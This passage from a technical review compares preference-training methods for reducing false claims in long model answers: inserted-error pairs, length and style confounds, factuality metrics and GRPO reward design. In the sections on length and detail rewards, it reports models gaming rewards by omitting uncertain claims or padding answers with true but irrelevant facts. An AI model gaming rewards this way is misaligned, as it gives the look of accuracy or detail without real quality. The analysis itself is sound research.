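| Llama-2 13B, Dolly | 18.2% | 14.3% | 12.5% | 12.7 → 15.4 | 2.1 → 2.2 |
| Llama-2 13B, MedQuAD | 9.0% | 7.2% | 5.5% | 13.0 → 19.0 | 1.0 → 1.1 |

In all four cases, KnowTuning had a lower error rate, by 0.5 to 1.8 points, but its answers contained more false facts because they were longer. Neither result can be credited to the inserted errors, because KnowTuning also had an extra training stage and used chosen responses written by a stronger model and preference pairs that directly rewarded including more facts.

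An ablation comes closer to isolating them. The team removed one kind of pair at a time from the 7-billion-parameter model's training, then had GPT-4 compare each resulting model with the one trained using the full method on 200 Dolly questions. On factuality, the model trained without falsified-fact pairs won 17 comparisons and lost 42, the one without missing-fact pairs won 22 and lost 33, and the one without shuffled pairs won 24 and lost 30. The remaining comparisons were ties.

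Each of the three removals took out the same number of pairs and kept the same chosen responses, so the comparison mostly isolates the effect of the rejected responses. A result of 17 to 42 is unlikely to be chance, which is evidence that the inserted errors improved accuracy. The evidence that they helped more than the other two kinds is weaker, because the differences between the three tests could be noise.

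In the same ablation, the model trained without the falsified-fact pairs won 46 comparisons on completeness and lost 97. This is odd because the editor had instructions to return as many facts as it received, so the pairs shouldn't have taught the model to include more. They may have taught it the style of the chosen responses, which were fluent prose, while the rejected ones were strings of short statements.

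Neither F-DPO nor KnowTuning was evaluated on biographies, and a literature search found no experiment that trained only on inserted-error pairs and scored biographies with FActScore. There is therefore much less evidence for this method on long answers than for ranking sampled answers with a fact-checker.

### How insertion goes wrong

The model can lower the loss by learning the editor's style. As Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) explain in *Style-Debiased DPO*, if some feature consistently sets the preferred answers apart from the others, DPO will teach it to the model, whether or not it has anything to do with what the answers say. If the editor overuses certain phrases or writes slightly longer sentences, every altered copy has such a feature. F-DPO's prompt calls for another, a confident tone in the false version.

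One sign of this problem is that a classifier can pick out altered copies from their wording alone. Another is that the trained model's tone changes more than its accuracy. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, F-DPO slightly lowered the overlap between Qwen2.5 14B's written answers and the reference answers. Chaduvula and colleagues attribute this to more cautious and concise writing. That caution may reflect better judgement about facts, or the model may just have learned to avoid a confident tone.

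Yamamoto and Kawahara's remedy is to make the style differences cancel. Their pairs don't contain inserted errors. The chosen response is a reference answer, and the rejected one is the model's own sample, which was factually right in about two thirds of cases. They reverse the preference in those cases and give each reversed pair a weight of

$$w = \frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the share of pairs whose rejected response is wrong. If two pairs in five have a wrong rejected response, $w$ is 2/3. The two ordinary pairs push the style one way with a total strength of 2, and the three reversed pairs push it back with a strength of $3 \times 2/3 = 2$. This exact balance holds only at the start of training and assumes that the style difference is the same in every pair.

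A trainer could adapt this to inserted errors by having the same editor rewrite some answers without changing any facts. Using these rewrites as the chosen answers in their pairs would offset the editor's style. More simply, the editor could return only the replacement words, and a program could insert them into the original. This keeps the rest of the text unchanged, although the replacements may still have a recognisable style.

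When the inserted errors are too easy to spot, the model soon ranks the chosen response above the rejected one in nearly every pair, but its own error rate barely changes. Training it only to imitate the chosen responses works equally well.

The F-DPO paper includes a related test on TruthfulQA, in which the model picks the one correct answer from several. Qwen2.5 14B was right 50.0% of the time before F-DPO training and 58.5% after. Training it only to imitate factually correct answers instead lowered its accuracy to 39.3%, so F-DPO's gain doesn't come just from seeing accurate text. However, the rejected responses included real hallucinations as well as inserted ones, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of inserted errors. Multiple-choice questions also don't measure how often the model makes mistakes in a long answer.

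Sometimes the supposedly false detail is true. If the editor changes "taught in Glasgow" to "taught in Edinburgh" and Tarrant taught in both cities, training makes a true claim less likely. This is most likely for details that can have several right answers, such as employers, awards and places of residence, and less likely for birth dates, which have only one. Fact-checking a sample of the altered details would show how often it happens, and a fall in the number of correct claims per answer after training would be a warning sign.

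Yamamoto and Kawahara's results suggest that true responses labeled as rejected can cancel out the benefit of training. Ordinary DPO didn't improve accuracy on their data, but their method did with the same reference answers. However, most of their rejected responses were true, and a competent editor inserting errors should produce far fewer true ones.

The last problem is that the starting answer may already contain errors. Sample A of the Tarrant biography has ten claims, two of them false. An editor who alters two claims at random has a 38% chance of changing at least one of the false ones. Training on that pair then rewards the model for its own mistake. If this is happening, particular errors from the starting answers will appear more often after training than before.

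### What insertion saves

Checking for that last problem need not take much work. Errors in the unaltered text do little harm because that text's effects on the gradient mostly cancel, so the trainer needs to check only the claims that the editor will change and their replacements. Two edits require four checks, however long the biography is, compared with the earlier estimate of about eight per sampled pair.

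This saving disappears if the loss also trains the model to imitate the chosen response, as KnowTuning's does. Imitation raises the probability of every word in the response, including any errors in the parts nobody checked.

In practice the saving has been modest. Lyu and colleagues report that the API calls for Dolly cost $8.45 with KnowTuning and $10.53 with sampled pairs, a difference of 20%. KnowTuning's figure also covers the extra questions and two other kinds of pair, so it is a poor measure of what the inserted errors alone cost.

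Inserting errors also shows exactly where each one is. For Mask-DPO, Gu and colleagues needed a trained annotator to find the false sentences in a sample. With an inserted error, a program can find the altered words by comparing the original and edited texts. The trainer could then apply the loss only to those words and avoid rewarding or penalising the editor's other changes.

Other researchers have used this precise labelling to train judges. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) had a 70-billion-parameter model make passages of text worse, then trained a smaller model as a judge to recognise the better version. The language model they wanted to improve learned mainly from its own ranked continuations.

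## Experiments that change where the pairs come from

Four experiments on text are relevant to the choice between sampled and inserted errors, but none trains the same model on the same biography prompts with each kind of pair. KnowTuning came closer to this comparison, but it also changed the chosen responses and added a training stage. The pilot study in *FLAME* varies the source of the chosen response, while *Teaching with Lies* (Pandit, Vinod and colleagues, 2025) varies the source of the rejected response. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues, 2026) and *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (Hossain and Karmaker, 2026) use rejected responses that are wholly or partly synthetic, and vary the training method.

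| Study | What changed | What stayed the same | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FLAME*, pilot | source of the chosen response | base model, people in the training set, source of the rejected response | correct claims in biographies |
| Pandit and colleagues | source of the rejected response | base model, task | detecting false medical answers |
| Erfanian and colleagues | training loss | base model, pairs | filling gaps in computer code |
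| Hossain and Karmaker | training method | base model, reference answers | extracting clauses from two texts |

### When the chosen response comes from a better-informed writer

The pilot used Llama-2 7B before any instruction training. The model wrote ten biographies of each of 495 people, with five example biographies in its prompt. It then wrote a second set with ten retrieved Wikipedia passages added to the prompt. Retrieval raised the model's FActScore from 39.1 to 55.4, so the second set should be clearly more accurate.

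The researchers trained one copy of the model to imitate its unassisted biographies, then applied DPO to at most 22,275 pairs of those biographies, ranked by FActScore. They trained another copy to imitate the retrieval-assisted biographies, then applied DPO with those biographies as the chosen responses and the unassisted ones as the rejected. The test covered 183 other people.

| Training | FActScore | Correct claims | False claims |
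|---|---|---|---|
| none | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| imitation of own samples | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| the same, then DPO on own samples | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| imitation of retrieval-assisted biographies | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| the same, then DPO with those as chosen | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

The final scores differ by 18.1 points, but the two DPO runs started from different models that were already 2.2 points apart, so it's fairer to compare each run with its own starting point. DPO on the model's own samples raised the score by 3.7 points, and DPO with retrieval-assisted chosen responses lowered it by 12.2.

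The second model stated almost as many correct claims as before DPO, but about 11 more false ones per biography. The pairs couldn't have taught it facts about the test subjects, who weren't in the training set. They more likely taught it to include the kind of detail that a writer can supply from Wikipedia passages, and without the passages it had to guess. The paper gives a similar explanation.

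The second copy got much worse, even though it had first been trained to imitate the chosen responses, which Rafailov and colleagues recommend when the pairs come from another source.

The two runs also differed in how pairs were labeled. FActScore ranked each pair of the model's own samples, whereas in the other run the assisted biography was always labeled as better than the unassisted one. Some of those labels must have been incorrect, but the average gap between the two sets was 16 points, so there were probably too few wrong labels to explain such a large loss.

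Both runs took their rejected responses from the model's unassisted samples rather than from altered copies, so the pilot is evidence about the chosen responses. It suggests avoiding chosen responses full of facts the model hasn't learned, and Gu and colleagues' test with a reference document supports the same conclusion.

Inserted-error pairs can avoid this problem if they are built from the model's own samples. Even when built from reference answers, they should carry less risk than the pilot did, because the training updates on the unaltered words mostly cancel.

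One more run would have tested insertion directly by changing only the rejected responses from the first run. The researchers already had thousands of scored biographies, so they could have kept each higher-scoring sample as the chosen response and had an editor insert factual errors into a copy to make the rejected one.

### When the rejected response is written to deceive

Pandit and colleagues changed the rejected response and found that deliberately written falsehoods worked better in that role than ordinary wrong answers. However, they trained their models to detect hallucinations in other answers, and didn't measure how many false claims the models wrote themselves.

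The experiments used Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The 17,000 training pairs came from MedHallu, a set of medical questions, and HaluEval, a more general collection. In each pair, the chosen response was a correct answer and the rejected response was a false answer from the same collection, written to be convincing. These false answers aren't altered copies of the correct ones, so they only partly resemble inserted errors.

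For the comparison, the team asked a language model the questions and kept its wrong answers. The paper doesn't identify that model, so these answers may not be samples from the model being trained.

One example question is whether induction chemotherapy has a role in treating a cancer of the upper throat. The failed answer was that it has none, and the deliberate falsehood was that it plays a critical role in reducing the risk of the cancer spreading in early-stage patients. MiniCheck, an automatic checker, gave the failed answer a 24% chance of being supported by the source text and the deliberate falsehood a 43% chance. Across the questions that MedHallu classes as hard, the averages were 25% for failed answers and 39% for deliberate falsehoods.

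In the test, the models classified answers to 1,000 MedHallu questions as true or hallucinated. Precision is the share of answers flagged as hallucinated that were in fact hallucinated, and F1 combines precision with the share of hallucinated answers that the model flagged.

| Model | Rejected responses in training | Precision | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | no training | 0.696 | 0.566 | 0.499 |
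| 3B | failed answers | 0.772 | 0.717 | 0.691 |
| 3B | deliberate falsehoods | 0.845 | 0.782 | 0.729 |
| 1B | no training | 0.406 | 0.494 | 0.108 |
| 1B | failed answers | 0.494 | 0.491 | 0.622 |
| 1B | deliberate falsehoods | 0.511 | 0.527 | 0.664 |

We can learn almost nothing about detection from the smaller model's results. If half the answers are false, a model that labels every answer as hallucinated gets an F1 score of 0.667. The best 1B model scored slightly lower, and its accuracy was close to chance.

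The 3B model did learn to detect false answers. Training with failed answers raised its accuracy by 15 points, about 70% of the 22-point gain from deliberate falsehoods. The paper reports two F1 scores for the better 3B model, 0.729 in this comparison and 0.759 elsewhere, with the same precision and accuracy. On a balanced test set, that precision and accuracy imply an F1 of about 0.76, so the higher score is probably correct.

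Training order is a more serious problem. Pandit and colleagues discarded falsehoods with a MiniCheck score below 0.25 and presented the rest from easiest to hardest. When they presented deliberate falsehoods in random order instead, the 3B model's F1 was 0.694, almost the same as the 0.691 for failed answers. It isn't clear whether the run with failed answers also went from easy to hard. If it didn't, the ordering could account for the whole advantage of deliberate falsehoods.

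Even if the advantage is real, it might not carry over to biographies. The false answers in the test came from the same benchmark as many of the falsehoods in training, so the model was trained on the kind of error it was tested on. Failed answers from a language model resembled the test less closely.

The paper's other results support this explanation. A 3B model trained only on MedHallu was 78% accurate on MedHallu and 59% on HaluEval. One trained only on HaluEval was 79% accurate on HaluEval and 64% on MedHallu. On three collections in neither training set, the model trained on both gained only 2.5 to 6.4 points over the untrained one.

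For a model that writes biographies, the same principle would favour rejected responses that contain its own typical errors.

### Inserted errors in computer code

If inserted errors are useful as rejected responses, training on both responses in each pair should work better than training on the chosen response alone. Erfanian and colleagues tested this with models that fill in a missing piece of code using the code before and after it, as autocomplete does in a programmer's editor.

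The chosen response was what the developer had actually written. For the rejected response, one of three strong OpenAI models wrote a plausible but false version. There were four kinds of error:

- a method name that doesn't exist
- an extra argument that the function doesn't accept
- a variable that the surrounding code never defines
- an imported package or symbol that isn't real

These are inserted-error pairs because each false version is an edit of the correct code. With an early prompt, the generators wrote false versions with names that began with "Fake" or "Bogus". Training on these would have taught the model only to avoid those words.

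The team trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on about 100,000 of these pairs. One version only imitated the chosen responses, another used DPO, and a third used ORPO, a loss that adds a preference term to ordinary imitation and needs no reference model. The main test, Delulu, has 1,950 gaps in seven programming languages and covers the same four kinds of error. The table shows the percentage of completions that matched the developer's code exactly, apart from spacing. The "cut" columns show the score after a program trimmed each completion to the right number of lines.

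| Training | 3B | 3B, cut | 7B | 7B, cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 45.9 | 52.0 | 42.9 | 48.8 |
| imitation of the chosen response | 58.7 | 59.2 | 61.7 | 61.8 |
| DPO | 13.3 | 16.9 | 24.2 | 25.8 |
| ORPO | 59.7 | 59.9 | 62.4 | 62.4 |

Nearly all the improvement came from imitating the correct code. Adding the inserted errors through ORPO gained only 1.0 and 0.7 points over imitation. The two methods also differ in their loss, so this doesn't measure exactly what the rejected responses contributed, but it suggests they contributed little.

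Both models did far worse on this test after DPO than with no further training, although DPO matched or beat the untrained model on a few general completion tests. Erfanian and colleagues blame completions that run past the end of the gap. This can explain only a small part of the drop, because trimming the completions recovered just 3.6 points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger.

A likelier cause is that DPO lowered the probability of both the correct code and the false version, as happened in Tajwar and colleagues' run on pairs of similar responses. The two responses here often differ by a single name. Imitation and ORPO both directly raise the probability of the chosen response, which would explain why they avoided the collapse. Tracking the log-probability of the developer's code during DPO would test this.

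The researchers also tested whether subtler errors are more useful. Three smaller language models judged each false completion without being told that it might be wrong, and the researchers sorted the pairs by how many judges the false completion fooled. Training on 5,000 pairs from each group gave scores of 32.7 for easy errors, 37.4 for medium ones and 37.7 for hard ones.

Those runs used only imitation, so the models never saw the false completions. At most, the result shows that gaps where a convincing error is possible make better training examples. Even this is doubtful, because training on 5,000 pairs drawn at random from the same pool gave a score of 18.7, when a random sample should have scored within the range of the three groups. All four scores are also below the untrained model's 42.9.

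Exact match is also a strict test. A completion can differ from the developer's code and still work, so a low score doesn't mean that every non-matching completion contains a hallucination. Biographies have no single correct wording, and a scorer that counts claims would penalize a model less for drifting from the reference text.

### Controlled errors in extracted lists

Hossain and Karmaker also found that imitation beat DPO, on a task with longer outputs. Their models read two texts about the same event or topic and listed which clauses overlapped, which conflicted, and which had no counterpart in the other text. The chosen response was a reference list that other language models had compiled and checked.

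Where possible, the rejected response was a flawed list from Llama-3.2 1B, a weaker model than most of the models being trained. When Llama had produced nothing suitable, a program corrupted the reference list instead, using wrong items from the same two texts to make them plausible. In a list of conflicts, for example, it could insert two clauses that actually agreed.

The study controlled the kinds of error more carefully than F-DPO or KnowTuning did. For overlapping clauses, the target was for half the rejected lists to have correct items replaced with wrong ones, a quarter to have items missing and a quarter to have wrong items added. Replacements had the largest share for every type of clause because they don't change the length of the list. Lists with missing or added items could have at most about a quarter fewer or more items than the reference.

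The table shows F1 scores for Qwen-3 8B, the strongest of the four trained models. The first column shows the best result from prompting alone. In this experiment, GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method, rewarded newly generated answers mainly for their F1 score.

| Clauses to extract | Prompting | Imitation | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| overlapping | 40.7 | 60.0 | 46.3 | 55.6 |
| conflicting | 22.7 | 50.8 | 18.6 | 39.5 |
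| only in the first text | 63.7 | 79.3 | 65.8 | 74.6 |
| only in the second text | 64.5 | 81.5 | 67.2 | 77.5 |

Across the four models and four types of clause, imitation beat DPO in all 16 comparisons. DPO still beat prompting in 12 of them, so its performance did not collapse as it did in the code study. Three of its four losses to prompting were on conflicting clauses.

Hossain and Karmaker suggest that the two lists in a pair may differ in too few items to give a strong signal. If so, the close similarity that makes inserted-error pairs precise also weakens their signal. But the learning rate for imitation was 40 times the rate for DPO, so the DPO models may simply have changed less.

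The DPO runs mixed the weaker model's errors with synthetic ones, so their scores can't show which kind was more useful. Because neither kind came from the model being trained, the study has no equivalent of a sampled pair.

### Why the answer depends on the task

The results differ most for chosen responses from outside the model. Imitating them made Llama-2's biographies less accurate, yet it produced the largest or nearly the largest gains in the code and extraction studies. This is probably because correct examples can teach a model to use information in the prompt. A model that fills a gap in code can usually work out the right name from the surrounding lines, and one that compares two texts has both in the prompt. When a model writes a biography from memory, the prompt doesn't contain the facts it needs, so a correct example about one person teaches it little about the next.

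Keeping the chosen response within what the model knows therefore matters most for biographies. A reference answer should be much safer when the question comes with a source document.

Results from using deliberate errors as the rejected texts range from helpful in detection to nearly worthless or harmful in code. This may be partly because DPO widens the gap in likelihood between a true text and a false one, but can make both less likely. The wider gap may still help a model that only has to tell the two apart, whereas a model that has to write the true text needs that text to become more likely in absolute terms.

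In Hossain and Karmaker's tests, Qwen-3 8B scored 75.1 on F1 when it was given two clauses and asked whether they conflicted, but only 18.5 when it had to find the conflicting clauses itself, with no extra training. The second task is also harder because it involves searching two whole texts, but we can't assume that a model that has learned to recognise an error has stopped making it.

Given the code and extraction results, imitating the chosen response is the first alternative to try against any set of inserted-error pairs. The order was reversed in the one study that tested both imitation and DPO on the model's own biographies. Imitating its own samples made Llama-2 slightly less accurate, and accuracy improved only when DPO contrasted the better samples with the worse ones.

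## How length and the number of claims distort the comparison

Suppose one biography makes 20 claims, 14 of them correct, and another of the same person makes 10, 8 of them correct. Their precisions are 0.70 and 0.80, so a trainer who ranks by precision makes the shorter one the chosen response. But the longer one contains six more true claims and four more false ones, so it is better for anyone who thinks a false claim does less harm than 1.5 true claims do good.

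A model can raise its precision by leaving out the claims it is least sure of. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* points out that an answer with one claim and an answer with 50 claims both have a precision of 1 if every claim is correct, but the one-claim answer is far easier to write.

FActScore originally included a penalty for answers with fewer than ten claims. *FLAME* dropped it, assuming that a separate helpfulness test would catch answers with too little information. The penalty wouldn't change the ranking here, because the shorter biography has exactly ten claims.

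F1@$K$, the harmonic mean of precision and recall at $K$, does change it. For an answer with $S$ correct claims out of $T$, where $S$ is at most $K$, the measure simplifies to

$$\text{F1@}K = \frac{2S}{T + K}.$$

With $K = 20$, the longer biography scores 28/40, or 0.70, and the shorter one scores 16/30, or 0.53. But the ranking depends on $K$, and the shorter biography scores higher when $K$ is below 10.

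VeriScore sets $K$ to the median number of claims extracted from answers on the same dataset. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* calls this constant semi-arbitrary because it doesn't reflect how many claims a complete answer could contain. The paper reports the number of correct claims instead.

F1@$K$ can also reward guessing. Until an answer has $K$ correct claims, adding another claim raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being true exceeds $S/(T+K)$, which is half the current F1@$K$. This threshold is 0.27 for the shorter biography, so adding a claim that is probably false can raise its expected score. Under precision the threshold is 0.80, and even a claim that is probably true can lower the expected score.

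### Fewer claims or fewer errors

The 2023 preprint by Tian and colleagues gives the average number of correct and false claims per answer, so we can see how much of the lower error rate came from writing less. The last column shows how many false claims the trained model would have made at the old error rate, given its new and usually smaller number of claims.

| Model and task | Ranking | Correct claims | False claims | False claims at the old error rate |
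|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, biographies | FActScore | 13.78 → 14.81 | 12.16 → 3.75 | 8.70 |
| Llama-1, biographies | confidence | 13.78 → 10.59 | 12.16 → 2.94 | 6.34 |
| Llama-1, medical | FActScore | 10.75 → 10.88 | 6.31 → 4.50 | 5.69 |
| Llama-1, medical | confidence | 10.75 → 12.31 | 6.31 → 6.88 | 7.10 |
| Llama-2, biographies | FActScore | 12.19 → 17.06 | 5.19 → 2.00 | 5.69 |
| Llama-2, biographies | confidence | 12.19 → 11.31 | 5.19 → 2.06 | 3.99 |
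| Llama-2, medical | FActScore | 11.75 → 12.53 | 6.75 → 3.47 | 5.84 |
| Llama-2, medical | confidence | 11.75 → 11.41 | 6.75 → 4.80 | 5.91 |

In every row the model made fewer false claims than the length of its answers alone would predict, so the training did more than shorten answers. Shortening still mattered a great deal for Llama-1's biographies, which FActScore ranking cut from 25.9 claims to 18.6 and confidence ranking cut to 13.5. By this calculation, shortening accounts for 3.5 of the 8.4 false claims that FActScore ranking removed and 5.8 of the 9.2 that confidence ranking removed.

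These shares depend on the order of the calculation. If we apply the new error rate first and the shorter length second, they fall from 41% to 18% for FActScore ranking and from 63% to 29% for confidence ranking. In either order, brevity accounts for a larger share of the gain from confidence ranking. Confidence ranking left slightly fewer false claims per biography than FActScore ranking, but also four fewer correct ones.

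The counts also limit how many errors the model could have corrected. After FActScore ranking, Llama-1's biographies had 8.4 fewer false claims and only 1.0 more correct claim. On balance, Llama-1 replaced about one false claim per biography with a true one and dropped the rest. With the same method, Llama-2 made 3.2 fewer false claims and 4.9 more correct ones, so its biographies became both longer and more accurate.

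FActScore ranking increased correct claims and reduced false ones in all four cases in the table. Confidence ranking did not achieve both in any of those cases, but it did for Llama-2-Chat's biographies, which are not in the table. There, correct claims rose from 19.0 to 20.9 and false ones fell from 6.4 to 4.8.

Some error rates in the preprint don't match its counts. It reports a rate of 43.2% for Llama-1's biographies before DPO, but the counts give 46.9%. For Llama-2-Chat's medical answers, the reported rate falls from 36.4% to 31.8% after FActScore ranking, but the counts give 35.9% after ranking, which is almost no improvement.

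Leaving out doubtful claims isn't necessarily a fault, and a developer can train a model to do it directly. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Mistral-7B write biographies and rate its confidence in each claim. They removed the claims it was least confident in until the rest reached a target precision, then trained the model to imitate the trimmed versions when prompted for that level of precision.

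None of the untrained model's biographies of 183 test subjects were entirely correct, compared with 23.6% of the trained model's when the prompt requested complete reliability. The trimmed biographies contained only claims that the model had already made, so the improvement probably came from choosing what to omit. When the prompt requested 90% reliability, only 12.6% of biographies met the target. The stricter target was, oddly, easier to meet, but very short answers at that setting would explain this.

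### Longer text with fewer claims

Answers can get longer while their number of claims falls, or the reverse. *FLAME* reports the average length of its models' answers, probably in characters. The table gives each length, followed by the numbers of correct and false claims. All the models were first trained to imitate human answers.

| Pairs in DPO | Biographies | Alpaca facts | FAVA |
|---|---|---|---|
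| none | 1,221 (21.1 / 26.8) | 969 (16.7 / 29.0) | 912 (21.2 / 25.8) |
| helpfulness | 1,494 (24.6 / 35.0) | 1,586 (22.9 / 34.6) | 1,540 (28.1 / 26.8) |
| factuality | 1,166 (19.8 / 23.9) | 1,192 (17.5 / 19.0) | 1,104 (20.0 / 15.9) |
| both | 1,395 (23.7 / 30.3) | 1,528 (23.1 / 28.7) | 1,422 (27.1 / 23.3) |

Training on helpfulness pairs made biographies 22% longer, and 70% of the added claims were false. Training on factuality pairs made biographies 5% shorter and removed 2.9 false claims per biography. About 2.4 of those would have disappeared if the model had written the same smaller number of claims at its old error rate, so most of the small improvement could come from writing fewer claims.

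On the other two sets, training on factuality pairs made answers more than 20% longer but reduced the number of claims by 20% and 24%. The extra text contained little that a checker could verify. A researcher who looked only at length would conclude that the model had become more informative.

Some of this shortening is sensible. In the researchers' examples, the model trained only for helpfulness wrote a detailed biography of Marianne McAndrew, an obscure subject, with many errors, while the full FLAME model wrote a shorter one. Both models wrote detailed and mostly correct biographies of Ji Sung, who is better known.

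### Pairs of similar length

The simplest way to stop DPO from learning to be brief is to pair answers of similar length. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* does this by taking, from ten answers to a prompt, the two with the largest gap in precision that meet two conditions. The gap must exceed 0.1, and the lengths $l_c$ of the chosen response and $l_r$ of the rejected one must satisfy

$$\left|1 - \frac{l_c}{l_r}\right| \le 0.1.$$

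A rejected response of 200 words can therefore only be paired with a chosen response of 180 to 220 words. The first condition excludes pairs whose responses differ too little in accuracy to teach the model anything. About 3,700 of the 4,000 prompts still produced a pair. The filter doesn't match responses on the number of claims, though, and FLAME's results suggest this may matter more than length.

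The experiments used Llama-3.1 8B Instruct. Before DPO, the model was trained to imitate the most precise of ten answers to each of about 3,000 other prompts, with no limit on length. It was then trained with either DPO or GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method that scores new answers throughout training. The table shows averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

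| Training | Precision | Correct claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| imitation | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| imitation, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| imitation, then GRPO for precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| the same, with a small reward for detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| GRPO for precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| the same, with a small reward for detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
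| the same, with a larger reward for detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Training the model to imitate the most precise answers raised precision but reduced the number of correct claims by a quarter. DPO on pairs of similar length then raised precision further and brought the number of correct claims above its original level. This is consistent with the case for matching lengths but doesn't isolate the effect of matching, because the two stages also used different training losses and no run applied DPO to unmatched pairs.

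The DPO model's win rate was only 37.8%. Matching lengths stopped the model from gaining precision by writing less, but it still became less helpful in other ways. The loss was slight on biographies, where its win rate was 48.3%, perhaps because biographies leave less room for irrelevant facts. In Tian and colleagues' trial, nearly every claim in a biography was about its subject.

In the paper's main comparison, online reinforcement learning with GRPO beat DPO by 16.6 points in win rate, but the GRPO run also had a reward for relevance, whereas the DPO pairs were based on precision alone. GRPO trained for precision alone is a closer match, and it beat DPO by 1.9 points in precision, 4.3 correct claims and 5.7 points in win rate. So about a third of the win-rate advantage came with the change of training method, and the rest came with the relevance reward.

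The online method sampled four answers per prompt in one pass over the 4,000 prompts, so it needed about 16,000 fact-checks, compared with 40,000 to build the DPO pairs. But it needed the verdicts during training, so the researchers had to cut the time for each check from two minutes to under five seconds.

### Rewards for detail and relevance

The reward in the GRPO runs has three parts. For an answer with $S$ correct claims out of $T$, it is

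$$R = \frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu\, b,$$

where $b$ is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to the untrained model's, and 0 otherwise. The judge during training was the untrained model itself. An answer in the wrong format scores $-1$.

The 1 in the first denominator prevents division by zero, but it also discourages very short answers. An answer with one claim scores 0.5 if the claim is correct, while an answer with 50 claims scores 0.98 if all are correct. This may explain why GRPO for precision alone didn't reduce the number of correct claims, although the paper warns that such rewards lead to less detail.

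The reward for detail is weak at the weights used in the experiments. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and no relevance term, the shorter of the two biographies at the start of this section scores 0.95 and the longer one 0.94. The longer one scores higher only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.12. The relevance reward is stronger. With $\mu = 0.1$, the judge's preference for the longer biography would put it ahead.

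When the reward measured detail but not relevance, the model could also raise its score with correct facts that didn't answer the question. In an early run, the researchers asked who Leon Wildes was. The model responded that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored well on both precision and detail.

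The table shows the same pattern on a larger scale. Adding a small reward for detail to the reward for precision raised both precision and the number of correct claims, but the win rate fell from 43.5% to 36.9%. The researchers inspected the answers and found that the model had added true but general statements that had little to do with the question. These answers would also score higher on F1@$K$, unless the scorer first removed irrelevant claims, as Amatya and colleagues did.

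Even with the relevance reward in place, a larger reward for detail lowered the model's win rate to 45.7%, although the model made 88% more correct claims than before training. Only language models judged quality, and no humans checked their judgments.

### Rewarding the facts an answer should include

Counting correct claims gives a minor fact the same credit as a central one. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* instead measures recall against a checklist of facts for each prompt. To build the checklist, the base model answers the prompt eight times. A checker compares the claims in these answers with Wikipedia, and a filter removes duplicates and unimportant facts from the claims that pass.

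During training, a model compares each new answer with the checklist and marks every item as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it, or missing. If $N_c$, $N_x$ and $N_m$ are the numbers of each, the two checklist rewards are

$$R_{\text{recall}} = \frac{N_c}{N_c + N_x + N_m}, \qquad R_{\text{precision}} = \frac{N_c}{N_c + N_x}.$$

Suppose Ilona Tarrant's checklist has five items: she was born in Leeds, came from a family of musicians, studied in Manchester, made her first recording of the Elgar concerto, and taught in Glasgow. Sample A includes four of them and omits her family background, so it scores 0.8 for recall and 1 for precision. Cutting it to its first sentence leaves only the birthplace. Precision stays at 1, but recall falls to 0.2.

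The checklist can't show whether claims outside it are true, so a third reward averages a small model's estimates of whether each claim is true. The researchers varied the weights of the three rewards while training Qwen2.5 14B. They set $K$ to 32 for LongWiki, a set of prompts based on Wikipedia articles.

| Weights for recall, precision and truth | FActScore | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall | LongWiki F1@32 |
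|---|---|---|---|---|
| untrained | 46.8% | 0.435 | 0.661 | 0.511 |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 48.8% | 0.424 | 0.678 | 0.508 |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 61.2% | 0.552 | 0.681 | 0.568 |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 69.5% | 0.679 | 0.434 | 0.464 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 69.6% | 0.724 | 0.369 | 0.422 |

The last row is best by FActScore alone, but its recall on LongWiki has fallen by almost half. The weights 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 give the best F1@32 and clearly raise precision without reducing recall. The loss of recall depends on the test, since rewarding truth alone slightly raised recall on LongFact, from 0.614 to 0.633.

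The paper also says that rewards based on FActScore consistently trade recall for precision, but its results show this only on LongWiki. In the runs that started from the base model, GRPO with a FActScore reward lowered recall on LongWiki from 0.661 to 0.532 but slightly raised it on the two other benchmarks that measure recall.

On a distilled model of the same size, DPO on FActScore-ranked pairs hardly changed recall, which went from 0.503 to 0.502 on LongWiki and from 0.403 to 0.407 on LongFact. Ranking the pairs by the new rewards gave recall of 0.505 and 0.432. It also gave higher precision on LongWiki, 0.584 compared with 0.538 for FActScore ranking. A trainer can therefore include recall in the ranking and still use ordinary DPO, though the gains here were modest.

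The checklist includes only facts that the base model produced in at least one of its eight answers, so an answer with high recall on it can still be incomplete.

### When the rejected answer is also right

Length can distort the DPO loss even when the label is correct. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the same change to every token shifts the total more for a longer answer. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.1. The total then falls by 10 for a chosen response of 100 tokens and by 20 for a rejected response of 200 tokens. The difference shifts by 10 in favor of the chosen response, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31, although the model has learned nothing about facts.

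Yamamoto and Kawahara describe two ways to correct the loss for length. One adds a margin based on the difference in length. The other, SamPO, compares equal numbers of randomly drawn tokens from the two responses. In the example, it would use 100 tokens from each response, so both sums would fall by 10 and the gap would stay at zero.

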